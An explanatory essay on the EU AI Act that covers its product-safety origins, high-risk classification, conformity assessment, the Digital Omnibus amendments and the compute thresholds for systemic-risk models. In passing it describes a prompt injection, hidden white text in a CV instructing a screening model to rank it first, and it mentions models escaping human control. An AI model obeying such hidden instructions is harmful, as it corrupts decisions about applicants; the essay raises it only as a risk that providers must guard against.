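# The EU AI Act as a hybrid of product-safety law and systemic-risk rules

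## How two kinds of rule came to share one law

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Most of it is product law. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls it "product safety legislation at heart". Whoever makes an AI system must bring it up to a common European level of safety, and the rules get stricter as the risk grows.

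Legislators added a shorter part of the Act during the negotiations to cover general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its duties depend on what a model can do, because nobody can list in advance everything people will use it for. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about whether the two parts make one coherent law. This matters in practice because many products now contain something covered by each part.

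### Systems and models

Suppose an AI laboratory trains a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more of it. The model can translate, write code, summarise contracts and compare a CV with a job advertisement. A software firm takes the model, adds a page where recruiters upload applications and a function that ranks them, and sells the result as a CV-screening tool. An insurance company buys the tool and uses it to shortlist applicants.

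The laboratory made a general-purpose AI model, and the software firm sells an AI system. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines both terms. An AI system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems. The legislators wanted to keep the two apart for legal certainty, according to *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy). A model becomes a system when someone adds further parts, and European Commission guidance counts an interface as one. When the model comes from another company, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls the model and the system "two distinct regulatory objects", each with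 its own responsible company.

Under the Act, the laboratory and the software firm in the example are both *providers*, because each develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The software firm is also a *downstream provider*, because its system contains a model. The insurance company is a *deployer*, because it uses the tool in its professional work. One company can hold several of these roles. A laboratory that builds a chatbot on its own model is the provider of the model and the downstream provider of the chatbot.

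Most duties begin when a provider first makes a system or model available in the EU, which the Act calls *placing on the market*. This applies whether a company sells the model or gives it away in the course of its business.

### Product law since 1985

The Act's product-safety rules rest on an idea from 1985. Until then the European Community, the EU's forerunner, had written all the necessary technical requirements for goods into legislation. The Commission calls this method the "Old Approach", as quoted by the Slovenian testing institute SIQ in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). Differing national rules also kept goods from crossing borders. The *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* approved a "new approach", partly to halt "the proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

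Under the new approach, legislation sets only the *essential requirements*, meaning the level of safety or other public protection that a product must reach. Standards organisations then write the technical specifications. For a toy, the law might require that no loose part can choke a small child, and the standard would give the dimensions of a test cylinder that no loose part may fit inside. The standards are voluntary, but authorities must presume that a product made to them meets the law. A manufacturer may use another method but must then prove that the result is safe enough.

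Manufacturers could show conformity with a certificate or test results from an outside body, or declare it themselves, though individual laws could limit these options. Authorities generally made spot checks on products already on the market rather than inspecting them before sale, and they could withdraw a dangerous product even when its papers were in order.

The EU later rebuilt this scheme as the New Legislative Framework, through two laws in 2008 and a market surveillance regulation in 2019. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the law professors Kaminski and Selbst, describes how the framework works for toys or lifts. The maker puts the product through a conformity assessment, applies the CE marking and may then sell it anywhere in the EU, where national market surveillance authorities monitor products on sale. The 1985 design has lasted well. Slides from 2024 by DG GROW, the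 Commission department for industry and the internal market, still list essential requirements first among the framework's features, followed by voluntary standards with a presumption of conformity.

The 1985 resolution required a product to be safe if people installed it correctly, maintained it and used it for its intended purpose, a condition that later caused trouble for AI. A lift's maker, the committee that writes the standard and the inspector all know that the lift is for carrying people between floors, so they can all ask whether it is safe for that purpose.

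### The 2021 proposal and the problem of purpose

The Commission was not planning an AI regulation when it adopted its AI strategy in 2018. Smuha attributes the change of course to gaps in the law that the Commission's expert group had identified, to civil society organisations that wanted binding duties, and to companies that wanted legal certainty. The Commission outlined a possible law in a White Paper in February 2020. It followed on 21 April 2021 with its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, whose stated target was the "risks of specific uses of AI".

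According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the draft AI Act would classify a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". The high-risk class covered two groups of systems. The first was safety components in products that already needed an outside check, such as certain machines and medical devices. The second was a list of stand-alone uses that mainly threatened fundamental rights. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, currently lists CV-sorting software as an example. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and standards could supply the detail.

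For most stand-alone systems, the provider would do the assessment itself. The Commission defended this by saying that the sector was innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. National authorities would enforce the rules, and the Commission estimated that they would need 1 to 25 extra full-time posts per member state. The duties on providers would not apply to most AI, including the spam filters and AI-enabled video games mentioned in the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

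The draft already stretched product law by applying it to harms that are hard to measure. A standards committee can measure the strength of a lift cable, but it is much less clear how it would measure an acceptable amount of discrimination in hiring. Kaminski and Selbst similarly argue that a framework built on predicting and measuring harm works well for some harms, such as physical injury, and poorly for violations of rights. Still, each system on the list had a purpose, which determined the rules that applied to it.

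A general-purpose model has no such purpose. In the Act, "intended purpose" means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The software firm in the example specifies recruitment, but the laboratory could specify almost anything, or nothing in particular. If the law treated the model as having no high-risk purpose, the laboratory would have no obligations, and the software firm would be responsible for training data it had never seen. If the law treated every possible use as intended, the laboratory would have to assess its model for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and every other use on the list, mostly in products that other companies had not yet invented.

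Kaminski and Selbst trace the difficulty to the draft's assumption that one actor develops an AI system and another uses it for a particular purpose. They argue that this assumption "breaks down" with general-purpose AI. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) adds that a model's developer, not the companies downstream, decides on its architecture, training data and built-in safeguards.

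The second gap was that some dangers come from a model's abilities rather than from any one product, so better paperwork between companies could not have closed it. The final Act's recitals, which Smuha reprints, mention models that lower the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, help find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or escape human control. No company would name any of these as its product's intended purpose, so a list of purposes was unlikely to cover them.

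### ChatGPT and the negotiations

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament. Both were still working on the draft when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023. The two then negotiated a common text with the Commission's help. According to Smuha, the rapid spread of generative AI, especially ChatGPT, pushed the EU to include duties for the makers of models.

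In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, Italy, France and Germany tried to keep rules on the models themselves out of the Act. Their *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) was a "non-paper", an informal document that governments circulate to influence a negotiation. It dealt with "foundation models", roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both young developers of such models. TechInformed quotes the non-paper's central claim, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Developers would publish model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model, and follow "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", a phrase quoted in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. There would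 be no sanctions at first, Euractiv reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). According to Agence Europe, the three governments wanted the legislation to concentrate on general-purpose systems and their uses.

The paper was a fair statement of the 2021 design, in which risk came from use, though it may also have been partly an attempt to protect national companies. Model cards would have partly helped the software firm, which needs to know what it is building on. The disagreement was about whether a model can carry risk of its own before anyone has given it a use. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, that ability may be present in every product built on the model, and checking the products one at a time is a poor way to find it. The recitals accept that a model can carry such risk, but they also partly accommodate the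 three governments' position. Under the recitals, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and it also depends on conditions of misuse and on how the provider releases the model.

The deal negotiators reached on 9 December 2023 kept binding duties for models. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for *systemic risk*, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Systemic risk means large-scale risk that is specific to these models and can spread through the products built on them. The Act presumes a model is this capable once the computation used to train it passes a set threshold.

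The three governments got part of what they wanted. The Act includes codes of practice, which providers can use to show that they meet their legal obligations. The non-paper had proposed codes as a replacement for such obligations.

| | AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Object regulated | A system with an intended purpose, such as a CV-screening tool | A model that many different systems can build on |
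| What triggers the duties | A listed high-risk use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Generality for the basic duties; very high capability for the extra ones |
| Kind of risk | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights from a particular use | For the most capable models, large-scale harm that can spread through many products |
| Form of proof | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself, and CE marking | Documentation, with the Code of Practice or another adequate method; no CE marking |
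| Enforcer | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |

The two kinds of rule overlap. Both impose duties on a "provider" that depend largely on "placing on the market", and both terms come from product law. Once harmonised standards exist for models, they can give model providers a presumption of conformity too. The Act also contains rules of neither kind, notably its bans on certain practices and its duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

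### From proposal to application

The Act was designed to apply in stages. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, sets out the original stages, with 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then changed the schedule. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* summarises this amendment, which postponed the high-risk rules, added prohibitions and gave the AI Office further powers.

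| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with duties that follow intended use |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its negotiating position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for foundation models |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes duties for models |
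| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act, which enters into force on 1 August |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans take effect |
| July 2025 | The Code of Practice for general-purpose models appears |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for model providers start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign the Omnibus |
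| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, without the postponed high-risk rules; enforcement against model providers begins |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban takes effect, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material |

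## From risk classification to CE marking

Before the software firm can sell its CV-screening tool in the EU, it has to work out which of the Act's rules apply. The Act bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, requires disclosure in some other cases and places almost no obligations on most AI.

### From banned uses to free ones

Article 5 contains the bans. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's working text of the amended Act, sets them out in full. One ban covers building a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet. Another covers using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. If the software firm added a feature that read employees' moods from their webcams, the feature would be illegal even if it was accurate.

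Most of the bans describe a practice, but the newest one, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, also depends on what a system can do. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system for that purpose. Under the wording the European Parliament and Council chose, a provider also breaks it if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An image generator advertised for making holiday cards could therefore fall under the ban. This focus on capability is close to the thinking behind the rules for models, although the ban applies to systems.

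The disclosure duties are much lighter. The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is one. For many systems these are the only specific duties. They can also apply in addition to the high-risk rules, so a recruitment tool that interviewed applicants by chat would have to meet both.

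A spam filter has no product requirements to meet under the Act, but its provider and professional users must still support their staff's understanding of AI, or "AI literacy". The Omnibus softened this duty. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, whereas they now have to take measures that support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level.

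### Two ways to be high-risk

The CV tool is high-risk because Annex III of the Act covers recruitment. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes systems meant to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates, which is what the tool does. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed, but it cannot add a ninth area by itself.

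The other way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through existing product law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. For example, software that looks for tumours in X-rays is a medical device. If the law on medical devices requires an outside assessment, the software is also high-risk under the AI Act. The Act relies here on a judgement about danger that medical device regulators have already made, whereas legislators had to make their own judgement for recruitment because there was no existing one to use.

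Article 6(3) lets some systems off the Annex III list. A system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it has no real influence on a decision, and if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common layout.
- It improves the result of finished human work, such as the wording of a letter that a recruiter has already written.
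- It looks for patterns in past decisions, for example to show a recruiter where two similar candidates got different marks, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, which might include translating applications before anyone reads them.

None of these exempts a system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants does this, so the firm's product stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application and makes every decision.

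Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. A provider that relies on one must write down its assessment before the sale, enter the system in an EU database and show the assessment to any authority that asks for it. The Omnibus shortened the database entry, which still names the condition the provider relies on but no longer summarizes its reasons. The European Parliament and Council called the shorter entry more proportionate, on the grounds that these systems pose no significant risk. That argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes what an outsider would want to check. Without the summary, a rejected applicant or a journalist can't see how the provider reached its conclusion.

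### What the firm has to build and write down

Articles 9 to 15 set the essential requirements for every high-risk system. They leave a lot unspecified, and most depend on the system's intended purpose.

The firm must manage risk throughout the tool's life. It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, for example that the tool ranks women lower for engineering jobs. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a busy recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening the files. The firm then tests the tool against measures and thresholds set beforehand, and reduces the risks until what remains is "acceptable", a level for which the Act gives no figure. The firm only has to address risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or through better information for users.

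The data used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If the firm trained its tool on ten years of hiring decisions by companies that mostly hired men, it would have to look for the resulting bias and correct it. To test whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the firm needs data on ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The Act allows the firm to use such data when synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough, provided it secures the data and deletes them afterwards. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, so the insurance company could run the same test on its own applicants.

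The firm must also write a technical file before it sells the tool. The file covers the tool's purpose, main design choices, data, test results and security. The tool must record events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. In the instructions, the firm must tell the insurance company how accurate the tool is, where it is known to fail and, if appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.

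Human oversight has to be part of the design. The insurance company's recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, disregard its ranking and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Finally, the tool needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An applicant might use white text on a white page to instruct the language model to put their CV first, and the firm has to protect the tool against such tricks.

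The X-ray software is subject to the same articles, but some of them are easier to apply to it. Doctors can usually establish later whether a patient had a tumour, so the company can count how many tumours the software missed. A hiring tool's accuracy is much harder to measure, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job.

### Who checks

The Act subjects the harder case to less scrutiny. For the CV tool, and for every other Annex III use except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Annex VI, the provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. This system includes written procedures for design, testing, data handling and complaints, and a statement of who is responsible for what. The provider then examines its own technical file to judge whether the tool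 satisfies the essential requirements. It also verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. No outsider sees any of this before the sale unless an authority asks.

For biometric systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd, the provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or a substitute issued by the Commission. Otherwise, including when neither exists, it must go to a notified body.

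The X-ray software goes through the procedure in the law on medical devices, and the notified body that already assesses the device examines the AI requirements at the same time. The notified body can inspect the training and testing data, demand further tests or run its own, and examine the trained model if its other checks are not enough. If the training data are inadequate, the company has to retrain the system before it can apply again. After issuing a certificate, which lasts at most five years, the notified body audits the company periodically.

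The Commission may require outside assessment for more Annex III uses, including the CV tool, if self-assessment turns out to protect people poorly. It must take into account whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Their capacity is limited, and the Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess AI systems if they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

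The Omnibus also introduced a list of codes that show which kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. With these codes, product law has begun to classify AI systems by their technology as well as by their use. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies such as AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement.

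### Declaration, mark and register

Once the assessment is complete, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, stating on its sole responsibility that the tool meets the requirements. Because the tool handles personal data, the firm must also state in the declaration that the tool complies with EU data protection law. The firm keeps the declaration for ten years.

The provider then adds the CE marking. Because software has no casing to print it on, the Act provides for a digital mark that users can easily find in the interface or through a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, as it would for the X-ray software but not for the CV tool. Few buyers are likely to know what this difference means.

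The CV tool must also be registered in the EU database before sale. Most of this database is public. The tool's entry shows its intended purpose, the kinds of data it uses, its basic logic, the countries where it is available, the instructions and a copy of the declaration. AI in products such as medical devices does not need an entry. Systems for the police and border authorities go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

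### After the sale

The firm has to keep collecting information on how the tool performs and check that it still meets the requirements. If the tool does not, the firm must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The insurance company must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, so the provider of the CV tool would have to report unlawful discrimination by the tool. For the X-ray software, such breaches are the only incidents to report under the AI Act, since the law on medical devices already covers injuries.

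Discrimination, however, is harder to notice than an injury, because each applicant sees only their own rejection and a pattern appears only when someone compares many results across groups. The reporting duty will therefore probably uncover little discrimination by the CV tool unless the firm and its customers look for such patterns themselves.

Software changes constantly, so the Act requires the firm to repeat the conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the tool every three months needs no new assessment if the firm described the retraining and its limits in the technical file and stays within them. The firm does need a new assessment if it starts to sell the tool for deciding which employees to promote, because that alters the intended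 purpose.

The line is harder to draw for AI agents. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, arrange interviews and draft rejection emails. An agent may adjust its behaviour as it works, through stored memories or feedback on earlier actions, without anyone releasing a new version. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That seems right, because a provider can hardly declare that a system conforms if it cannot describe how the system now behaves. The paper recommends starting with a complete inventory of what the agent does, which data and systems it touches, and whom it affects.

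### The missing standards

Words such as "acceptable", "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" give the software firm little to measure. Harmonised standards should supply measurable criteria, as they do for toys and lifts, and give a firm that follows them a presumption of conformity.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards at the Commission's request. According to Nannini and colleagues, the seven main drafts cover quality management, risk management, logging and human oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data set quality, and bias. By early 2026 only the quality management draft had completed its public enquiry, when people outside the committee can read and comment on it. The other six were still confidential working drafts. To save time, CEN and CENELEC had decided to publish the six most delayed drafts directly after a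 positive enquiry vote, and they aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. In July the legislators were still citing the delay as a problem. Even a finished standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed it and published its reference in the Official Journal.

The recitals of the Omnibus record the delay but do not explain it. The committee has to work out how to measure discrimination in systems as different as those for exam marking and border control, which is probably much of the reason. The standards also have to be consistent with those for medical devices, lifts and the other products in Annex I. Meanwhile, the technology keeps changing, and Nannini and colleagues report that the main surveys of attacks on AI agents appeared too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation,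 which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

If the standards organisations miss their deadline or neglect fundamental rights, the Act allows the Commission to issue *common specifications* instead, which create the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, these specifications were also delayed.

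### What the Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council responded by postponing the high-risk duties. Those for Annex III uses, including the CV tool, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. They argued mainly that standards, guidance, national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late, and that keeping the old dates would have raised costs unjustifiably.

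This argument has some merit. A small firm with no seat on the standards committee could not read most of the drafts, and it might have spent heavily on a method that the final standard made obsolete. Makers of biometric systems would have needed notified bodies while the arrangements for those bodies were behind schedule.

The argument for the delay is weakest for products like the CV tool. Its provider can assess the tool without a notified body or a standard, and the requirements have been in the published law since 2024. Yet the Annex III uses got sixteen extra months, while products that depend more on standards and outside assessment got twelve. Member states were also partly at fault because they were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, and their lateness leaves the people the rules are meant to protect waiting longer for that protection.

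The postponement will have effects after 2027 too. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The recitals of the Omnibus extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. If the software firm launches its tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling it without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the insurance company's tool has no such deadline. The exemption's effect depends on how often firms redesign their products. Software that nobody updates loses customers, so many old systems will probably come under the rules eventually. Still, the exemption gives firms a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

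The Omnibus also changed what counts as high-risk in a product. A *safety component* was previously defined as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Both parts remain, but a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control do not count. The legislators feared that the old wording would cover harmless AI just because it was part of a regulated product.

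On an industrial press, a camera system that stops the machine when a hand comes near is clearly a safety component. A system that adjusts the speed to save electricity has a different purpose, but it still qualifies if a fault in it could make the press run dangerously fast, because the new text still covers every system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The definition is therefore narrower than before, though perhaps less so than the recitals suggest. The main objection is that the provider determines the intended purpose, and may describe a feature as a convenience without closely examining how it could fail.

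The legislators moved the law on machines from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already contained the laws on cars, aircraft and trains. The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, so the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The stated aim was to avoid overlaps between the two laws while keeping a consistent level of protection. Protection may still differ, because the Commission will be adding "health and safety requirements", whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The difference may be small for most machines, since a discriminatory fault can also be a safety fault, as when a camera guard recognises dark-skinned hands less reliably.

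For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Omnibus allows the Commission to lift specific AI Act duties that duplicate product law, but only where the product law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and either the Parliament or the Council can block its decision. A maker of X-ray software that already runs a risk management process for medical devices might then be exempt from part of the AI Act's risk management requirements.

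The legislators wanted to spare companies duplicate work, but their reasoning is not entirely consistent. In one recital they refer to minimising duplications, but in another they state that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". The Act already allowed companies to combine the two sets of tests and documents. The new power, however, can remove a duty altogether, and its effect on safety will depend on how strictly the Commission judges whether two duties are equivalent.

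| | CV-screening tool | Software that finds tumours in X-rays | Camera guard on an industrial press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Recruitment is on the Annex III list | It is a medical device that needs outside assessment | It is a safety component of a machine that needs outside assessment |
| Source of the AI requirements | The AI Act | The AI Act, minus any duties the Commission switches off | The Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them |
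| Who assesses it before sale | The provider | A notified body | Whoever the Machinery Regulation requires |
| Entry in the Act's EU database | Yes | No | No |
| When the duties apply | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 |

### Model rules before product rules

Because of the delay, the product rules will take effect after the rules for general-purpose models, even though the model rules were added to the Act later. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and the product rules will apply sixteen months after that at the earliest.

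For now, the laboratory that trained the language model can be fined for poor documentation, while the firm that uses the model to rank job applicants has none of the high-risk duties. The AI Act does not yet require anyone to test the ranking for bias or sign a declaration that it works. The firm is still subject to the Act's bans and disclosure duties, and to data protection law, which Nannini and colleagues note has its own rules on automated decisions about people.

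The reversal also keeps one of the model rules from fully serving its purpose. The laboratory must give companies that build on its model enough information to meet their own obligations under the Act, but most of those obligations do not yet apply to makers of high-risk systems. The software firm can request the information today, but it will have no conformity assessment to use it in until December 2027.

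## How a model comes to be treated as a systemic risk

In practice, whether the laboratory in the example has the extra duties for systemic risk depends mostly on how much computation it used to train its model, although the Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention computation.

### What the definition requires

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), reprinted by Osborne Clarke, builds on the Act's general notion of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Both an unlikely catastrophe and a likely harm of moderate size can therefore count.

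The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which is probably the most restrictive condition. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. A small model can rank job applicants unfairly just as a large one can, so on a strict reading unfair ranking is not a systemic risk, however many people it affects. Help with designing a pathogen could be a systemic risk if only the most advanced models can give it.

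According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" changes as the technology advances. This can produce odd results. If cheap models everywhere could give the same help with pathogens, the risk would no longer be specific to the leading models, even though the danger to the public would have grown.

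The next condition is a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The market test applies even to a harm such as an epidemic, which fits the Act's first stated purpose of improving the internal market. The European Commission's plainer explanation mentions risks to fundamental rights and safety, and the risk of losing control over a model, but does not mention the market.

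Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that contain it. For example, hidden instructions like the white text in a CV might work just as well on a bank's chatbot or a school's tutoring program built on the same model.

Khutsishvili's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's definition of systemic risk assumes a causal link between a model's capabilities and systemic risk without demonstrating one, and that it neglects the institutions and settings that determine whether harm occurs. The first criticism is fair, since the definition itself ties systemic risk to the most capable models. The second is only partly right, because the recitals take misuse and release into account and Article 55 requires providers to consider risks from a model's use.

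### Which models are general-purpose

A model can carry systemic risk under the Act only if it is general-purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model turns on "significant generality", for which it gives no figure. The European Commission decided that a complete list of the tasks such a model must perform was not feasible, and chose an "indicative criterion" instead. A model is normally general-purpose if two things are true:

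- Its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, and 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or it can turn text into images or video.

The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It based the figure of 10²³ FLOP on a recital that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size and found that this amount was typical.

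An earlier working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains that its earlier examples included models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, and that it came to see those models as unrepresentative. When the guidelines appeared in July 2025, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with enough compute to meet the higher figure, and another 126 that might meet it.

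The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it does one narrow job. A model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

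### Working out the compute

The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. For some large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every token.

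Suppose the laboratory trains two models on the same 15 trillion tokens, one with 400 billion parameters and one with 70 billion:

- 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Both models are far above 10²³ FLOP, so both normally count as general-purpose. Only the 400-billion-parameter model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and falls under the presumption. A model trained on this much text crosses that threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

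The laboratory could also push its 70-billion-parameter model over the threshold by training it on about 24 trillion tokens, because training compute depends on the amount of data as much as on the number of parameters. In the Commission's examples, training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model more than six times as large used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens.

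A provider can instead estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the 10²⁵ threshold.

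The computation counted toward the systemic-risk threshold generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning after the main training run. If a provider has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to write all 100, unless the data are public. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. Leaving out safety tests is sensible because otherwise a provider could cross the threshold by testing its model more thoroughly.

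### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main run starts. The laboratory may therefore have to give notice of its 400-billion-parameter model before the model exists. The notice gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. The laboratory doesn't have to notify the Commission about its 70-billion-parameter model, but it must keep a running total of the compute in case later training takes that model over the threshold.

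The laboratory can argue in its notice that the larger model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The laboratory might show that the model performs poorly on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), or forecast its scores if training is still under way. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data and expected use of tools. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

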